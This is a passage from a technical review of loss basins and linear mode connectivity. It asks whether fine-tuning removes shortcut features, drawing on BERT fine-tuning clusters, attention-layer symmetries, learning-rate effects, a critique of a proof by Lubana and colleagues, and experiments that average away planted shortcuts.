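To sort all 100 networks, the team needed a finer measure than the loss barrier. Suppose that the losses at five evenly spaced points on a line are 0.50, 0.30, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50. No point lies above the straight-line average of the ends, so there is no loss barrier. There is still a ridge in the middle, because the stretch from the second point to the fourth rises from 0.30 to 0.45 and falls back. The convexity gap measures such ridges. It is the largest barrier on any part of the line:

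CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over a and b of B(γ(a), γ(b)), with a and b between 0 and 1.

In this example, the convexity gap is 0.15. Juneja and colleagues estimated the gap for every pair of networks, using 512 held-out examples and points spaced a tenth of the way along the line between the two networks. They then used a clustering algorithm to group networks with small gaps between them. For each task they compared two clusters, although on CoLA the smaller one contained only one network.

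| Training task | Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI | HANS, shared words, accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | QQP, F1 score | 87.9% | 87.2% |
| QQP | Questions with reordered words, F1 score | 43.6% | 42.4% |
| CoLA | Sentences from the same sources, correlation with true labels | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA | Sentences from other sources, correlation with true labels | 0.537 | 0.576 |

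The contrast is clearest for MNLI, where all 12 networks in the smaller cluster scored at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean on HANS. On QQP, the clusters differed by only about one point on the reordered questions. On CoLA, the one network outside the main cluster scored highest of the 48 on sentences from unfamiliar sources.

The MNLI clusters do not simply separate networks with a shortcut from networks without one. With an accuracy of 30.1%, the larger cluster still got most of the HANS pairs wrong. HANS also contains pairs where the second sentence is a complete phrase of the first but does not follow from it. For example, "If the dog barked, the cat ran" does not imply "The dog barked". Networks in the smaller cluster tended to do better on these pairs. Juneja and colleagues infer that the larger cluster responds to sentence structure, which it sometimes uses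 as a shortcut, while the smaller cluster treats a sentence as an unordered set of words.

A network's position relative to the two clusters also predicted its HANS score. When the team halved the sample to 256 examples, the correlation weakened to a magnitude of 0.65. Clustering by plain barrier height gave a correlation of only 0.49. The sharpness of the loss around each network, which some researchers consider a sign of poor generalisation, was a poor predictor. Distance in weight space separated the clusters very well, so the team acknowledges that behaviour may be most closely tied to distance rather than to the barrier itself.

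They also measured the gaps between the QQP networks at three stages of fine-tuning to check whether the poorer networks just needed more training. Some networks near the boundary between the clusters drifted towards the larger, better cluster. Networks near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre, so further training on the same data would probably not have moved those in the poorer cluster to the better one.

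Several of the paper's results limit its conclusions. The smaller MNLI and QQP clusters were also slightly worse at the original tasks, so general quality might explain part of the difference between clusters. On QQP, accuracy on the original task matched the pattern of convexity gaps better than accuracy on the reordered questions did. The team measured original-task accuracy on the same examples as the gaps, which may have inflated the match. Networks fine-tuned from RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture and longer pre-training, did better on HANS and had convexity gaps of similar size, but did not form clear clusters.

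The clusters also weakened when the team trained the new final layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network. With the rest of the network frozen, training a linear final layer is a convex problem, so different runs reach nearly the same solution and start full fine-tuning from nearly the same weights. This suggests that the random final layer caused much of the separation, though that layer cannot explain the outlier on CoLA, where all runs began with the same final layer.

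These results contradict the sibling claim for BERT on MNLI and QQP. Any two low-loss networks in the same basin are linearly connected, so two siblings separated by a barrier cannot both be in their parent's basin. Strictly speaking, the parent was not in a basin for these tasks at all, because it could not perform them with an untrained final layer. It is better to think of the parent as a high-loss starting point from which fine-tuning can reach more than one basin.

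### Small perturbations and longer pre-training

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied how easily fine-tuning runs separate. They copied a network partway through training, changed the copy's weights slightly, and continued training both on the same examples in the same order. This removed the ordinary randomness of training, so any barrier that later appeared between the two networks had to come from the change in weights.

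In a small image network trained from random weights, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same change made after 0.5% of training produced much smaller barriers. Halfway through training, it took a change about 10% as large as the network's random starting weights to produce one. Reordering the neurons did not remove the barriers, so the networks probably differed in more than neuron order.

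Fine-tuned image networks were generally much more stable. The team pre-trained a ResNet-50 on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other. Fine-tuning was more stable when it started from later pre-training checkpoints, and more stable going from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 than the reverse. Vision transformers behaved similarly in that larger and earlier changes led to larger barriers.

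Language models did not follow the same pattern. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pre-training steps, and the final checkpoint produced the largest barriers on two of the five tasks. Longer pre-training could also make fine-tuning less stable for OLMo, a language model that generates text, when they fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. They speculate that long pre-training overfits the model to its original data and makes it brittle, but they did not isolate the cause.

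This complicates the explanation suggested by RoBERTa, which was pre-trained longer than BERT and showed no clear clusters. RoBERTa also differs from BERT in its training objective and settings, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of longer pre-training. For large language models, the evidence supports neither the claim that each parent has a single basin nor the claim that more pre-training leads to one. All these experiments compare siblings with each other and do not measure the loss along the line from a fine-tuned model back to its parent.

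For image networks, the distance between two networks' weights predicted the loss barrier between them well, but Kwok and colleagues found little or no relation for fine-tuned language models. A short move in weight space is therefore weak evidence that a language model stayed in the same basin.

### Symmetries of attention layers

Some barriers between transformers may come from symmetries that matching the order of neurons does not remove. Each attention layer in a transformer has several heads, which compute scores for how strongly each word draws on the others. A head's query matrix Q and key matrix K affect these scores only through the product QKᵀ.

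In the simplest case, Q and K are single numbers. The pairs (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both have the product 6, so heads with either pair give the same scores. The average of the two pairs is (0, 0), which gives every word the same score. This may create a barrier between two networks that compute the same function. Matrices allow many more such changes, because replacing Q with QUᵀ and K with KU⁻¹ leaves the product the same for any invertible matrix U. The matrices that produce the head's output can be changed in a similar way.

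*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows how position encodings affect these symmetries. BERT and other older models add the position encoding to the input, which preserves all the symmetries. Many recent language models use rotary encodings, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. The rotation sits between Q and K in the product, so U has to commute with it. For a head of dimension 64, this reduces the free parameters in U from 64² = 4,096 to 64.

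The team then designed a method that matches the heads of two networks and aligns the weights inside each head. They tested it on small transformers whose first attention layer they had reset and retrained from different seeds. Matching only the order of the heads left 62–91% of the original loss barrier. Aligning the weights inside the heads as well reduced this to roughly 7–12%. Most of the apparent barrier in these networks was therefore unrelated to how they classified their inputs.

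When the team reset every layer, they found connectivity only on small datasets. On ImageNet and three large text collections, barriers remained after alignment. Tran and colleagues point out that this does not prove the networks are disconnected, because nobody can verify that an alignment method has found the best match.

Resetting weights removes what the networks inherited from their parent, so this experiment provides little direct evidence about ordinary siblings, which start with the same Q and K in every head. But it does show a gap in the evidence from BERT. Juneja and colleagues tried to match the neurons within each head and found them already in matching order, but they did not align the heads under the larger set of transformations. Still, hidden symmetry alone would not explain why their clusters predict HANS scores, since two networks that differ only by a symmetry give the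 same answers.

### Learning rate, training length and optimiser

The learning rate can determine whether a network is able to stay in a valley. If the loss is ½hθ², where h measures the valley's steepness, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes θ to (1 − ηh)θ. The network approaches the bottom only if η is less than 2/h. When h is 50, a learning rate of 0.02 takes it to the bottom in one step. A learning rate of 0.1 quadruples its distance from the bottom at every step, until it leaves the valley or training breaks down.

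Neyshabur and colleagues tried both of these learning rates. Fine-tuning generally worked better at 0.02. At 0.1 it failed to converge on the X-rays and did significantly worse on the sketches. Networks trained from random weights usually did better at 0.1. Neyshabur and colleagues did not measure the steepness of the valleys, so the calculation above is only a possible explanation. But people who choose the learning rate that gives the best accuracy may routinely choose one that keeps a fine-tuned network near its parent. The sibling result would then partly reflect the learning rates people usually use. Lubana and colleagues used cues to test a separate question, whether a larger learning rate would also remove a shortcut.

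Longer training moves a network further mainly while the learning rate is high. Leaving aside momentum and weight decay, the distance a network moves is at most the learning rate times the length of the gradient, summed over all steps. On the DomainNet tasks, Neyshabur and colleagues trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and divided the learning rate by 10 after epochs 30, 60 and 90. If the gradients had stayed the same length, the first 30 epochs would have accounted for 90% of the possible movement. Extending the final stage of such a schedule would hardly move the network.

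On the X-rays, they kept the learning rate constant and fine-tuned for 200 epochs, long enough for the network to overfit. They found no barrier between its best checkpoint and its last, whereas networks trained from random weights had a small one. Because this test compares two points in a single run, it is closer to testing whether a fine-tuned network stays in its pre-trained basin than a comparison of two networks fine-tuned from the same weights. However, neither checkpoint was the pre-trained network itself.

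Kwok and colleagues also found that changes made early in fine-tuning led to larger barriers than later changes. Together with the trapped BERT runs, this suggests that a network usually settles into a basin early in fine-tuning. If so, another epoch on the same data is unlikely to move it out, but a high learning rate in the first steps could affect which basin it enters.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may also matter. Kwok and colleagues found that small image networks trained from scratch separated more easily with the Adam optimiser or with weight decay. Larger batches and a slower initial increase in the learning rate made the networks more stable.

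Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, compared AdamW, a variant of Adam, with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts whole weight matrices at once. They constructed a network with two hidden neurons for which the two optimisers favour zero-loss solutions in separate regions, and proved that any path between the regions must reach a loss of at least ½. The separation was less drastic in small GPT-2 language models that they trained from scratch. After they aligned the models' symmetries, loss barriers of 0.18 to 0.45 remained on straight lines between models trained with the same optimiser, but a path with one bend reduced them to between 0.01 and 0.06. A bent path also connected an AdamW model to a Muon model at low loss.

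Even two models trained with the same optimiser were therefore in different basins by the straight-line definition. None of these models was fine-tuned from a common parent, so the results do not show that changing the optimiser for fine-tuning would move a network out of its parent's basin.

### Correcting a network on its own task

Fine-tuning a classifier to remove a shortcut is more likely to keep the network in its pre-trained basin than the fine-tuning in most of these experiments. The classes stay the same, so the network keeps its trained final layer. It also starts with a low loss on the old data, and often a fairly low loss on the new data. BERT, by contrast, starts with a random final layer, which puts it at a high loss between several basins.

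Pre-trained networks appear hard to move out of their loss basin as long as the data stay the same. Yunis found that branches of a training run end in the same flat region if they split late enough, and Kwok and colleagues needed a large disturbance to separate two copies of a half-trained image network. But fine-tuning to correct a shortcut changes the data, which also changes the loss landscape. Kwok and colleagues cite work by Vlaar and Frankle in which pre-training on related data lowered the barrier between two points of a single training run, while pre-training on random data raised it. Fine-tuning on images that differ only slightly from the biased ones may therefore keep a network in its basin more reliably than fine-tuning on images that contradict what it has learned.

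Because the final layer stays in place, an experimenter can test directly whether the corrected network remains in the original network's basin by interpolating between their weights and measuring the loss on the biased pictures along the line. If the loss stays low throughout, the two networks are still linearly connected. If the loss is low at both ends but rises in between, the corrected network has moved to another basin, or its neurons no longer match the original's. If the loss climbs steadily towards the corrected network, that network has lost its ability to classify the biased pictures, and the absence of a barrier is not evidence that it stayed in the basin.

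## Does sharing a basin mean sharing a mechanism?

Fine-tuning that keeps a network in its original basin is certain to preserve the shortcut only if networks in the same basin rely on the same attributes. The main support for this premise is a conjecture by Lubana and colleagues.

### The conjecture and its converse

The conjecture is that two networks with low loss on the same data have different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path connects them, even after allowing for symmetries of the architecture such as reordering the neurons.

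The case against fine-tuning needs the converse, that different mechanisms always produce a barrier.

| Claim | Equivalent form | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture: a barrier that no symmetry removes implies different mechanisms | Networks with the same mechanism can be linearly connected | Two networks with the same mechanism and a barrier that no symmetry removes |
| Converse: different mechanisms imply a barrier | Linearly connected networks have the same mechanism | Two networks with different mechanisms and no barrier |

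Either claim could be true without the other. The BERT clusters, which had barriers between them and different HANS scores, are consistent with both claims, as are the cases in which Lubana and colleagues changed a mechanism by deliberately creating a barrier. But a pair with a barrier cannot refute the converse, that models without a barrier between them share a mechanism. Testing that requires checking whether any pairs without a barrier have different mechanisms.

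Whether the conjecture holds depends heavily on which symmetries it allows for. Take a network with a single hidden neuron, f(x) = w₂·relu(w₁x), and one training example with x = 1 and target 1. The weights (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) compute the same function and give the right output. Halfway between them, at (5.05, 5.05), the output is about 25.5 and the squared loss is about 600. Reordering neurons can't remove this barrier, because there is only one neuron. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that such barriers can be arbitrarily large and, under further assumptions, that reordering neurons does not bound them.

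Lubana and colleagues reply that training rarely finds such lopsided solutions, since weight decay tends to balance the layers. Their main text allows for all architectural symmetries, but their appendix allows only for reordering. The appendix's version is hard to defend for transformers, because *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) reports that aligning further symmetries can reduce or even eliminate a barrier. Kwok and colleagues' image networks started as near-identical copies, yet the barriers between them remained after reordering. These networks would also be counterexamples to the appendix's version if they relied on the same attributes, which the team did not test.

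### The proof for attributes of different complexity

Lubana and colleagues' Theorem 1 is a special case of the conjecture's converse, although they present it as a proof of the conjecture in a simplified setting. They assume that two networks have different mechanisms and conclude that no reordering of neurons can linearly connect them. The theorem applies only when the two networks rely on attributes of different complexity.

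The network has one hidden layer of N neurons, and its output is their average:

f(x) = (1/N)·[relu(w₁·x) + … + relu(w_N·x)].

Labels are 0 or 1, and the loss is zero only when the output equals the label. Each input contains several coordinates that predict the label perfectly and others that are pure noise. A number K measures how complex each predictive coordinate is. At K = 0, one threshold separates the classes. At K = 4, the coordinate takes values near −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, up to a scale factor. Even values belong to one class and odd values to the other, so the classes alternate across five slabs.

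The proof begins with two zero-loss networks that have no loss barrier on the straight line between them. Loss can't be negative, so it is zero everywhere on the line, and the output for each training input always equals its label. Along the line, the number entering each neuron changes at a constant rate. If that number crosses zero, the neuron switches on or off, and its output bends upwards because relu is convex. Upward bends can't cancel each other, so the network's output can stay constant only if no neuron switches anywhere on the line. The same neurons must therefore be active in both networks for every training input, which Lubana and colleagues call matching activation patterns.

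They next rely on an extreme form of simplicity bias, in which a trained network uses only the simplest perfect predictor. This lets the proof describe each network by a single attribute. They take the extreme form from earlier work, including a paper by Shah and colleagues whose theorem covers only the first steps of training.

The last step is to show that attributes of different complexity produce different activation patterns. According to Lubana and colleagues, a network that relies on an attribute of complexity K has to fit 2K linear pieces, so each of its neurons is active for a fraction 1/(2K) of the inputs. If two networks have different values of K, their neurons are active for different fractions of the inputs. So however the neurons are ordered, some input must activate a neuron in one network but not its partner in the other.

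### Gaps in the proof

Lubana and colleagues assert the firing rate of 1/(2K) without deriving it. The formula is undefined at K = 0, where they state elsewhere in the same appendix that neurons are always active, a rate of 1. It also looks wrong for larger K. The neurons have no bias terms, and the slab coordinates and the noise are symmetric around zero, so a neuron that responds only to these fires on half of the inputs whatever K is. If so, firing rates could still distinguish K = 0 from K = 4, but not K = 2 from K = 4.

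The step about activation patterns needs every output weight to be positive. Suppose two neurons both receive 2t − 1 as input, and their output weights are +1 and −1. Both switch on at t = ½, but their contributions cancel, so the output stays constant. Ordinary networks have output weights of both signs, so their activation patterns can differ even along a flat line.

Positive output weights also prevent the network from fitting the more complex attribute. A sum of convex functions is convex, so if the output depends only on the K = 4 coordinate, its value at 0 can be at most the average of its values at −1 and 1. If the network fits the labels at −1 and 1, which are both 0, its output at 0 can't exceed 0, but the label at 0 is 1. The same problem arises for every K of 2 or more. Unless a network memorises examples by their noise, it cannot reach zero loss through such an attribute, and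 the theorem has no pair of networks to apply to. Allowing negative output weights would let the network fit the attribute, but then the argument about activation patterns fails.

Lubana and colleagues also trained networks with 512 hidden neurons on 50,000 inputs that had one attribute with K = 0 and another with K = 4. In some runs, they randomised one attribute so that only the other predicted the label. They then tested each network with one attribute randomised. The table gives the change in loss as a multiple of the original loss.

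| Predictive in training | K = 4 randomised in the test | K = 0 randomised in the test |
|---|---|---|
| K = 0 only | 0.0 | 22.79 |
| K = 4 only | 26.31 | 0.0 |
| Both | 0.0 | 18.84 |

The network trained on both attributes ignored the complex one, as simplicity bias would suggest, and was linearly connected to the network trained on the simple attribute alone. No reordering connected the networks that used the simple attribute to those that used the complex one. Two networks that both used the complex attribute could be connected only after reordering.

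These results are consistent with the converse for one pair of attributes in a small network. They do not confirm the theorem, because a network of exactly the form the theorem states could not have learned the K = 4 attribute as well as the trained networks did. The trained networks presumably had output weights of both signs.

The team also reports that networks with different mechanisms differed more in their activation patterns, but the measure they describe compares only the fraction of neurons that are active. Two networks can have equal fractions and different patterns. For example, in one two-neuron network, the first neuron might fire on both of two images and the second on neither, while in another, each neuron fires on a different image. Half the neurons are active on each image in both networks, but no reordering of the neurons makes the patterns match.

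### A flat line between two mechanisms

When all neurons are always active, as Lubana and colleagues report for K = 0, any two networks have the same activation patterns. The proof therefore does not imply a barrier between two networks that each rely on a different linear attribute.

The smallest example has two weights. Let the core attribute s and the shortcut c both equal the label, which is 1 or −1, throughout the training data. The model's output is

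a·s + b·c,

and the loss is the squared difference from the label. A model with (a, b) = (0, 1) uses only the shortcut, and one with (1, 0) uses only the core attribute. On the line between them the weights are (t, 1−t). Since s and c are equal in training, the output is always the label and the loss is zero at every point.

Now randomise c. Half the time it still equals the label and the loss is zero. The other half, it has the opposite sign, so the output is (2t − 1) times the label and the squared error is 4(1−t)². The average loss is

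2(1−t)²,

which is 2 at the start, 0.5 at the midpoint and 0 at the end. The two models have different mechanisms and lie in the same basin, which refutes the converse as a general claim.

There is no barrier on the randomised data either, because the loss, 2(1−t)², never rises above the straight line from 2 to 0. The loss itself falls from 2 to 0 as the mechanism changes, so measuring only barriers would miss the change even on a counterfactual test set.

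Ordinary fine-tuning can follow this line. Fine-tuning the shortcut model on decorrelated data, in which c is random, gives an average loss of (a − 1)² + b². Gradient descent from (0, 1) then goes straight to (1, 0), so it removes the shortcut completely without leaving the basin.

### Equal complexity and margins

Lubana and colleagues concede that any two solutions of a linear system can be interpolated whatever their mechanisms, but they describe such exceptions as "primarily theoretical". They argue that gradient training tends towards the solution with the largest margin, the one that separates the classes most widely for weights of a given size. If a dataset contains several equally complex predictors, such a solution uses all of them, so a network trained on that dataset would already have learned the other network's mechanism.

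This is roughly what happens in the two-weight model. Gradient descent from (0, 0) on the biased data ends at (½, ½), where the model uses both attributes equally. It still relies on the shortcut, so its loss is 0.5 when c is random. The training loss is also constant along the line from (½, ½) to (1, 0), but only the model at (1, 0) is invariant to the shortcut. Learning every attribute at once rules out a model that uses only the shortcut, but a path of constant training loss still connects the model that partly relies on the shortcut to the one that doesn't use it.

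Equal complexity doesn't guarantee equal use either, because a stronger cue can dominate a weaker one. Suppose the shortcut is ten times as strong, so that c is 10 or −10. The shortcut is still linear, but gradient descent from (0, 0) now ends at (1/101, 10/101), where the shortcut supplies 99% of the output. The theory is also mismatched, because margin maximisation usually describes losses such as cross-entropy, which keep pushing the weights to grow, while Theorem 1 assumes a loss that reaches exactly zero.

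Restricting the claim to mechanisms that differ in complexity still leaves the most important cases, because a typical shortcut, such as a box in a fixed position, is much simpler than the shape of an animal. Lubana and colleagues infer that ordinary fine-tuning can work well only if the desired mechanism is about as complex as the shortcut mechanism, and that otherwise the network has to cross a barrier.

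Even this narrower claim does not hold for every pair of zero-loss networks. Take a network with twice as many neurons as it needs. In version A, the first half of the neurons detects the shape and the other half has incoming weights of zero. In version B, the first half has incoming weights of zero and the other half detects the box. The output weights are the same in both versions. Because relu(tu) = t·relu(u) for positive t, the output along the line is

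(1−t)·f_A(x) + t·f_B(x).

Both terms predict the training label correctly, so the loss stays at zero however complex the shape is. The proof of Theorem 1 misses this case because the idle neurons receive an input of exactly zero at one end, so they can become active without a bend. Training is unlikely to leave half a network idle, so the converse might still hold for most trained networks. But that would depend on how training behaves, so it would need evidence from trained networks.

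### Curved paths between cue networks

For image networks, Lubana and colleagues compared models trained with cues and models trained without them, using VGG-13 and ResNet-18 on all three of their datasets. Every straight path between the two kinds of model crossed a barrier, even after reordering. This is weak evidence for the converse, because separately trained ResNets can keep a barrier after reordering for other reasons. A fair test would also include pairs of separately trained networks that both rely on the cue. The team describes such a control for the networks with one hidden layer, but not for the image networks.

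Quadratic curves did connect the two kinds of model, whether the team fitted the curves to images with cues or without cues. Theory also predicts that a continuous low-loss path exists. The team relies on a result by Simsek and co-workers that requires a suitable activation function and only one more neuron per layer than the minimum for zero loss.

The mechanism therefore changes along such a curve. The loss stays low on the images used to find the curve, but not on counterfactual images, which were not used to find it.

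Behaviour also changes along curves between other kinds of network while the training loss stays low. Zhang and colleagues found a bent low-loss path between GPT-2 models trained with AdamW and with Muon. Along this path, the loss on a different text collection fell below the straight-line average of the losses at the two ends. *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) describes a method for finding curves that are flat as well as low. It reports better accuracy under severe distribution shift at points between the ends, though with only one pair of end networks per architecture. Neither study tested which attributes the models used.

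### Interpolating between a network and its fine-tuned version

Straight lines are a stricter test, because the converse predicts that a straight line without a loss barrier joins only networks with the same mechanism. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), Wortsman and co-workers started with zero-shot image models, which can classify images for a task without training examples from it. They fine-tuned each model on the task and then interpolated between the old weights θ₀ and the new weights θ₁. Accuracy on the target images stayed high all along the line, though it was higher for the fine-tuned model, while the zero-shot model coped better with images from other sources. Mixtures of the two also did better than the fine-tuned model on images from other sources. This method, WiSE-FT, works because robustness changes along the line with little change in accuracy on the target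 task.

The experiment also compares a parent directly with its fine-tuned version, which the sibling experiments did not. It is weaker evidence about mechanisms, because a model can become more robust by recognising objects better without changing which attributes it uses.

Each mixture can be written as θ₀ + ατ, with α between 0 and 1, where τ = θ₁ − θ₀ is the task vector, the total change in weights from fine-tuning. At α = ½, the weights have changed by half that amount. A negative α moves the weights away from θ₁ and off the segment between the two networks, so the absence of a barrier on that segment does not imply that the loss stays low at negative α.

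In the two-weight model, the task vector from shortcut to core attribute is (1, −1), and each step along it reduces reliance on the shortcut. Something similar may happen inside larger networks. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) reports that when two networks are linearly connected, mixing their weights mixes their features in approximately the same proportions, in almost every layer. If a cue produces a feature of strength 4 in one network and 0 in the other, the feature would have a strength of about 2 at the midpoint. The network's answers may change more abruptly, because they depend on which class has the highest score.

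Language models can also behave differently at different points on the line between two sets of weights. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) uses WiSE-FT to mix the weights of an early and a late checkpoint from one fine-tuning run on reasoning problems. The early checkpoint produces more varied solutions, the late one is more often right on its first attempt, and the mixture combines both strengths. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) reports no sharp loss barriers between base language models, which have had only their initial training on text, and their post-trained versions, which have been trained further. Post-training can change a model's behaviour substantially, so this suggests that connected models need not behave alike, though the result does not rule out small barriers.

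Mixing two models does not always help. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) applies mixing to a speech recognition model fine-tuned on Turkish. On a test set from another source, the mixed model had a word error rate of 8.71%, while the two models it came from had rates of 7.95% and 9.18%. A flat path between two models makes it possible to choose a model along the path, but it doesn't ensure that any model there is better than both of the original two.

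Mixing networks can also reduce performance. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) describes networks trained on satellite images from different bands of light. A small learning rate and a large batch seemed to lead them to the same minimum, and the barriers between them were close to zero. On test data containing both bands, however, mixed networks lost up to 15% in average precision, with larger drops when the bands were further apart in frequency. The near-zero barriers therefore did not show that the networks had learned interchangeable features.

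### Averaging away planted shortcuts

The most direct evidence comes from *Fuse to Forget*, in which Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) gave language models known shortcuts and then averaged the models' weights. They fine-tuned BERT to classify short film reviews as positive or negative. In about a sixth of the reviews, they inserted special tokens and set the label by a rule about those tokens, such as which of two came first. They also inserted a special token at random into some of the remaining reviews, without changing the label. Fine-tuning continued until the model followed the rule more than 95% of the time.

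Two models trained with different rules both classified ordinary reviews well. Along the line between their weights, accuracy on ordinary reviews held steady and sometimes exceeded that of both models. Accuracy on reviews labelled by either rule fell, and both shortcuts were largely gone around the midpoint. When the two models shared one shortcut and each had another of its own, the shared shortcut remained with a small drop in accuracy and the others weakened.

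Task vectors help to explain the pattern. If M models start from the same weights θ₀, their average is

θ₀ + (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_M)/M.

Averaging M models keeps a change they all share at full size but shrinks a change found in only one to 1/M of its size, or one sixth for six models. An average of six models, each trained on a different shortcut, lost nearly all the shortcuts and classified ordinary reviews significantly better than the individual models did. Training a single model on the six datasets combined removed only a few of the shortcuts. Zaman and colleagues also found that shared abilities tended to depend on similar weights in different models, while unshared ones depended on separate weights.

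These lines connect models with different mechanisms without any drop in accuracy on ordinary reviews, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that sharing a basin means sharing a mechanism. This doesn't strictly refute the claim, because the team measured accuracy and not loss. Each model's training data also included reviews labelled by a planted rule, and accuracy on those reviews did drop midway along the lines. Whether two models count as sharing a basin therefore depends on whether the test data include those reviews.

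Weight averaging also works on less artificial biases. Zaman and colleagues trained one model on tweets where the author's gender predicted the label and another on tweets where the author's age did. In each set, 80% of the positive tweets came from one group and 80% of the negative tweets from the other. They report that averaging the models' weights can reduce social biases by up to 68% without harming task performance. However, averaging preserves whatever the models share, so if several models fine-tuned from one biased parent all inherited its shortcut, their average would keep it.

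## Fine-tuning on data without the shortcut

Linearly connected networks can rely on different attributes, so fine-tuning could in principle remove a shortcut without leaving the basin. It usually did not in the experiments of Lubana and colleagues, who fine-tuned networks on images without the cue. When they put the cue back, it still determined many of the networks' answers.

### The learning-rate study

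Lubana and colleagues trained VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks on images of which 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100% carried a cue. Training lasted 100 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of 10 at epochs 40 and 80. They then fine-tuned each network for another 100 epochs on the original images, without cues. The fine-tuning rate started at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, which they call small, medium and large, and fell on the same schedule. They matched the neurons of each fine-tuned network to those of the network it started from, then ran the four cue tests at points along the straight line between their weights.

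This experiment measures the loss along the straight line between a fine-tuned network and its parent on the parent's own kind of data, which the sibling experiments did not measure. With a small or medium learning rate and a cue share below 100%, there was no loss barrier on images with cues, and removing or randomising the cue affected both networks similarly. A large learning rate produced a barrier and a network that was clearly invariant to the cue. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Dominoes.

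These results fit the idea that networks in one basin share a mechanism, but the learning rate could have caused both the barrier and the changed mechanism. A higher rate moves the weights further and overwrites more of what the network has learned. The large-rate run also starts at 0.1, the rate used in the original training, so it amounts to repeating that training in full on clean images from a different starting point. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that large rates improve robustness to shortcuts across datasets, models and optimisers, so large rates may help for other reasons too.

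When every image in the original training set carried a cue, fine-tuning with even a small learning rate produced a network that reacted differently from the original and was separated from it by a loss barrier. Lubana and colleagues explain that the original network's output did not depend on the photograph at all. It had no mechanism that worked on images without a cue, so fine-tuning had to build one.

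The networks with lower cue shares had already learned to classify photographs without the cue. At a share of 60%, for example, four in ten training images had none. Fine-tuning these networks on more such photographs probably starts at a fairly low loss, so the gradients are small and the weights move little. A network trained only on cued images starts at chance accuracy on these photographs, and its high loss produces large gradients.

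The perfect-cue networks are weaker evidence that fine-tuning removed the shortcut. Lubana and colleagues describe the large-rate networks as invariant to the cue, but the perfect-cue networks only as behaving differently on the counterfactual tests. A network could behave differently because it now recognises cue-free photographs it used to guess on, and still follow the box whenever there is one.

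### Fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images

People correcting a network often have few images without the shortcut cue. To simulate this, Lubana and colleagues set aside 2,500 training images without cues and trained a ResNet-18 on the other 47,500, of which 60% to 90% carried a cue. The two sets shared no photographs, so the network never saw the same photograph with and without its cue.

They then compared four ways of using the clean images. Two were ordinary fine-tuning, one at a medium learning rate and one at a small learning rate. Last-layer retraining froze the network and trained a new final linear layer for 100 epochs. Linear probing then fine-tuning, a method from *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), began the same way and then trained all the weights for 20 epochs. As a control, they trained a network from scratch on the 2,500 images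 alone. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks whose original training data had a cue share of 90%.

| Method | Cue removed | Cue kept | Cue randomised | Image randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium rate | 67.2 | 95.4 | 49.6 | 46.6 |
| Fine-tuning, small rate | 64.7 | 97.9 | 15.3 | 90.7 |
| Last-layer retraining | 59.3 | 70.7 | 24.6 | 40.7 |
| Linear probing then fine-tuning | 59.7 | 56.6 | 19.8 | 37.8 |
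| Training from scratch | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.7 |

The network fine-tuned at a small learning rate classifies 64.7% of clean photographs correctly, which would look like a success on an ordinary test. With a random cue added, its accuracy falls to 15.3%. When the photograph is random and the cue defines the right answer, its accuracy is 90.7%. The network has learned to recognise photographs, but it uses that ability almost only when the cue is absent.

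A rough calculation shows how the networks behave when the cue and the photograph conflict. In the randomised tests, the two agree by chance in about 10% of the pictures. If the network trained at the small rate does as well on those pictures as it does when the cue is kept, they contribute 9.8 of its 15.3 points in the cue-randomised test. The remaining 5.5 points come from the 90% of pictures where the two conflict, so the network follows the photograph in about 6% of conflicts. The same calculation on the image-randomised test shows that it follows the cue in about 90% of conflicts.

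At the medium rate, the network follows the photograph in about 45% of conflicts and the cue in about 41%. The shortcut is much weaker but still has nearly as much influence as the object. After last-layer retraining, the network follows the photograph in 19% of conflicts and the cue in 37%, and in the other 43% it chooses a class that neither indicates.

After linear probing then fine-tuning, the network still uses the cue. A random cue reduces its accuracy to 19.8%, and it follows the cue in about 36% of conflicts. Comparing accuracy with and without the correct cue would miss this, because the network scores 56.6% with it and 59.7% without it. The two scores are close, seemingly because the correct cue points to the right class but also disturbs a final layer that the team first trained on images without boxes.

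The other four networks score 12 to 20 points higher on clean photographs than the one trained from scratch, which has no shortcut, so they kept something useful from their original training. But on photographs with a random cue, only fine-tuning at the medium rate does better than training from scratch (49.6% against 47.5%). With the other three methods, the inherited shortcut lowers accuracy on these photographs by more than the inherited knowledge raises it.

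Lubana and colleagues also tried a large learning rate on the 2,500 images, but left the results out of their comparison, they say to save space. They report in an appendix that it produced good invariance to the cue, but that accuracy on clean photographs was often "rather poor". They had expected this, because a large rate makes fine-tuning roughly equivalent to training from scratch, which needs far more data.

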